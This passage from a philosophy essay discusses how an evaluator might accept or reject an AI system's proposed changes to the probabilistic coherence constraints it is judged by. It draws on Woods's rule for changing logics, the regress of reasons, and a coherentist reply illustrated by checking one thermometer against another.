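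Woods's rule for changing logics could be adapted to this purpose. The evaluator would accept a change only if the new constraints were no worse than the old ones by the standards of both. Suppose the system points out that two questions about an election don't negate each other, because the election might never take place. The old rule was meant only for true negations, so the pair was faulty by the old standard as well as the new one, and the evaluator accepts the change. If the system instead proposes that its answers to an event and its negation may sum to 1.2, the change is acceptable only by the new rule, so the evaluator rejects it. However, this test also protects bad starting constraints, since an evaluator who began with the 1.2 rule could use it to reject the correct one.

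The system could contest this rule too, perhaps by objecting that the veto favours whoever wrote the first set of constraints. The evaluator would need another rule to settle that objection, and the system could also contest that rule, so the regress of reasons arises again.

The regress refutes any claim that an evaluation assumes nothing. It doesn't refute the coherentist, who can accept that every test holds something fixed but deny that any one thing is fixed in every test. In a passage Woods quotes, Hjortland makes the same point about logic, that we can't revise all its laws at once but no law has to be beyond revision. Similarly, a technician who checks one thermometer against a second has to trust the second during that check, but she can test it later, for example against boiling water.

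The comparison fails if all revision depends on some core of logic, since nobody could check that core without using it. The coherentist would then have to exempt that core from revision, although a belief we can't give up isn't necessarily basic. Additivity, single-number credences and complete preferences are more like the thermometers, because an evaluator can rely on them in one test and question them in another. But an evaluator who never lets any result count against a constraint can't defend it as open to revision.
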